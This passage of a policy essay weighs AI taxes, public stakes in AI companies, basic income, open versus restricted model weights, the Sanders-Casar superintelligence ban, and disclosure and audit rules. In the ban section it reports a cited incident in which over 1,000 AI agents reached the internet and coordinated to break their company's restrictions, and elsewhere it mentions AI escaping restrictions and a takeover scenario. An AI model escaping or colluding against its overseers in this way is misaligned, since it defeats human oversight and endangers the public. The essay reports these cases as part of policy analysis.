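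Revenue from the token tax shrinks because, in this analysis, income shifts from software to the chips and robots it runs on. A 20 percent tax on software income raises 3 percent of output if software earns 15 percent of output, but only 0.2 percent if software's share drops to 1 percent. The comparison shows the direction of each effect but not its size, because it leaves out how people would change their saving in response.

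Owners can also move their capital to a country that taxes it less. A finished data centre is hard to move, but a company can build the next one abroad. Growiec and colleagues think most of these policies would work much better if countries coordinated. They also cite a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that moving its headquarters would not reduce what it owed.

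Taxing profits would not make companies much more careful. In the earlier example of a company that released a system before finishing its safety tests, a 50 percent profit tax would cut the gain from $10 billion to $5 billion, still far more than the company's own expected loss of $0.5 billion. The tax could increase the risk if it pushed development into a country with weaker safety rules.

### Public stakes in AI companies

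Taking shares instead of profits would work even while AI companies lose money. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. It would cover those with annual sales above $200 million, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to an estimate in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). A yearly dividend of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. But companies that lose money rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay people.

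The fund would also have votes, which seven commissioners would use to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders said Americans must have "the ability to slow it down", and the fund is one of the few remedies that could both pay people and restrain dangerous development. But it would also give seven political appointees great influence over the country's most powerful technology, so anyone worried about concentrated power would want to know who could remove them.

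Critics told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies offshore. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Because companies would pay the tax only once, it would give them less reason to leave than an annual tax, but investors might doubt that the government would stop at one.

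Trump has also shown interest in government stakes, with what Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calls "a dealmaker's eye for profit". The government already owns 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. OpenAI may give the government a 5 percent stake, although Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary.

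A government that owns part of a company has a reason to regulate it less strictly. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time" (*Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*). Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and delaying its next model for safety tests would reduce its value by 4 percent. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose $2 billion, and one with a 50 percent stake would lose $20 billion. AI companies may therefore welcome a government stake, and Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic could be seeking insurance against regulation.

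A government that took all its citizens' interests into account would still be more careful than a private owner. In the example of the company that skips its safety tests, a public owner with half the shares would gain $5 billion from the early release. If Americans bore a quarter of the damage from a disaster, their expected loss would be $25 billion, so the government should wait. But officials might count the dividend, which voters receive this year, and ignore a disaster that will probably not happen while they are in office. A 5 percent stake without votes looks like a particularly bad choice, because it creates a conflict of interest while giving the public little money and no control.

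Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. Their argument is more plausible when the public can vote its shares. A fund that owned a small part of every company, instead of half of a few, would have less reason to protect AI companies from safety rules, but it would also have less power over those companies.

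Giving shares to AI companies' own workers would help fewer people. If OpenAI's employees owned the whole company, they would profit when its software replaced call-centre workers elsewhere. To help the people AI replaces, ownership would have to include them too.

### Cash payments

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum with no conditions. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found greater well-being and only small reductions in how much people work, but no country has adopted such a scheme permanently. An equal payment doesn't change the dollar gap between a rich person and a poor one, so its effect on inequality depends heavily on who pays the tax that funds it.

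Cash payments can give workers some bargaining power while employers still need their labor. Someone who gets $1,000 a month whether or not she works can wait longer for a better offer. But the money gives her no power over an employer who doesn't need her, and if few people had work to withhold, a later government might find it easy to cut the payments.

The payments could also shrink as a share of capital income without anyone voting for a cut. Growiec and colleagues point out that owners would have a reason to lobby for payments to grow more slowly than income from capital. If payments began at 20 percent of capital income and grew by 2 percent a year while capital income grew by 10 percent, they would be worth only about 4 percent of it after 20 years. Universal basic capital is harder to erode this way because people's claims grow with the capital, though a legislature could still abolish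 those claims.

Cash payments have no direct effect on catastrophic risk, and their political effect could go either way. People with secure incomes would have less reason to resist automation. But engineers and construction workers whose jobs depend on the AI boom would also have less to lose from a pause. Growiec and colleagues compare policies only under the assumption that AI does not take over. If autonomous AI came to own most of the capital, they expect the human economy to shrink towards nothing as a share of the whole, and these policies could redistribute only that share.

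### Restricting AI or spreading it

Money alone does little to prevent a catastrophe, so people who worry about one tend to favour limits on who may build advanced AI. Governments could require a licence, and companies could keep secret their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The opposite policy is open release, in which a developer publishes the weights.

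One argument for restriction is that nobody can recall published weights. If a model turns out to help people make biological weapons, a company that kept it private can switch it off or block dangerous requests. But if thousands of people have copied the weights, they can remove the safeguards and keep using the model. Another argument is that the risk grows with the number of developers. Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With five organisations, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5 percent. With 500, it is more than 99 percent, and it would still be about 39 percent if each organisation's risk were a tenth as large. A few developers can also agree to slow down more easily than hundreds can.

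But this calculation leaves out what the five organisations might do on purpose. If only a few companies had advanced AI, every other business would depend on them, and a government that controlled them could monitor and suppress its opponents with tools that nobody else had. Supporters of open release argue that no small group deserves that much trust. Open release would also let outside researchers look for faults that the developer had missed or hidden, and let small businesses use AI without paying monopoly prices. Published weights would be hard for anyone to withdraw, whether a future dictator or a responsible regulator.

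Open release of AI models would do less for workers than it might seem. It would spread the software but not the chips and robots, so anyone without a data centre would still have to rent one to run the free weights. Competition would also make AI cheaper. In Jackson and Kanik's model, cheaper AI hurts the workers it can replace unless the government compensates them.

A bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 has a related problem. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, according to the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). A summary, *Section by Section* (2026), raises both concerns by quoting Musk's warning that AI is like "summoning the demon" and his prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs". The moratorium would probably slow AI, and if Krugman is right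 about crowding out, it could free money for investment that employs more people. But it would also limit the supply of data centres, so the owners of existing ones could charge more.

A government could partly avoid this conflict by licensing only a few AI developers and then capping their prices or taxing away their monopoly profits, as governments have often done with electricity companies. Jackson and Kanik find that a price cap at the competitive level has the same effects as competition. Workers whom AI replaces would still need compensation, but there would be more income to pay for it. The weakness of this approach is that the government would have to stay politically strong enough to regulate companies on which much of the economy depended.

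### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

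The sponsors present the bill as a fight against both oligarchs and extinction. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes "AI oligarchs" building machines that humans cannot control. It also cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. But the sponsors' summary of the bill contains nothing about wages, layoffs or unions.

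The bill would help workers mainly because it defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Such AI could replace most office workers, so banning it would preserve much of the bargaining power that full automation would destroy. The ban would not help workers whom narrower AI can already replace, or those whose employers use software to monitor them.

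The definition may also be too broad. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying AI with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

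Whether the ban helped the leading companies would depend on how courts or regulators read the definition. If the definition covered today's best models, those companies would lose their most valuable products. If it covered only future models, they could keep selling what they had while the pause stopped smaller rivals from catching up. The later approval process might also favour large companies, because they can afford more lawyers and safety tests.

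Sanders's two proposals would also work against each other. Investors value AI companies so highly partly because they expect AI to become much more capable. If the ban halved the companies' value, the public fund would be worth $3.5 trillion instead of $7 trillion, and the yearly payment would fall from $1,000 to about $500. A smaller payment might be worth accepting for a lower risk of extinction, but voters who had grown used to the larger one might not agree to the cut.

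Even some people who share the sponsors' worries oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects a permanent ban by one country, though he supports an AI agency and can see arguments for a temporary pause. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill has not become law, and the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar now wants the next Congress to consider a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

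### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Companies could slow down together without waiting for Congress, but antitrust law may be an obstacle. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The allegations remain unproven.

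The subscribers have a serious argument. If four car makers agreed to delay safer or cheaper models, their customers would pay the same for worse cars while the companies saved money on research, and an AI slowdown could affect subscribers the same way. But American law generally requires proof of an agreement, and competitors who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. The law also usually protects companies that ask the government to regulate their industry. The case for liability is therefore much stronger if the companies privately agreed on when to stop than if their leaders only called for new laws.

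Workers could gain or lose from a coordinated slowdown. It might protect their jobs for longer, but companies that met to discuss it could also discuss prices or wages, and the owner-class critique gives good reason to be suspicious of such meetings. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

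Guidance could allow companies to share evidence of dangerous behaviour and compare safety tests, while forbidding them to discuss prices, pay or customers. A joint pause is harder to allow, because it restricts competition by design. A government order to pause would be safer, because the companies would not need to agree and voters could hold somebody responsible. That is an advantage of the Sanders-Casar approach, even for people who think their bill goes too far.

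### Measures both camps could support

Both camps want more information, even though they disagree about open release. IPPR wants employers to disclose how they use AI at work, and safety researchers want developers to disclose dangerous abilities and accidents. One law could require developers to report within days when an AI system escapes its restrictions, and require large employers to report which tasks they have given to AI and how many fewer people they have hired as a result. The employers' reports would also help economists measure slower hiring, which layoff announcements don't show.

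Disclosure depends on companies knowing and telling the truth, so outsiders need to check. California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up the law's implementation. In the U.S. Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would create an AI evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy. The bill names risks to "healthy labor and other markets" alongside public safety and national security. Auditors could test whether a model helps people make weapons, and whether software that sets pay or chooses whom to hire treats workers fairly. They would be less independent if the companies could choose, pay and dismiss them.

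Auditors see only what a company shows them, so they may miss a skipped test that employees know about. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help both an engineer who reports a dangerous model and a nurse who reports that her hospital's AI makes serious mistakes. It would need to override confidentiality agreements. It would also need to cover contractors, because companies often give them sensitive testing and data labelling. These rules would cost much less than a pause and need not restrict who can build AI, although small developers might need simpler requirements.

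An auditor could truthfully report that an AI system is safe, works well and will replace 10,000 people. The report would give those people some warning, but no income and no power to refuse. A report that nobody could control the system would protect people only if someone, such as a government, had the power to stop the company from releasing it.
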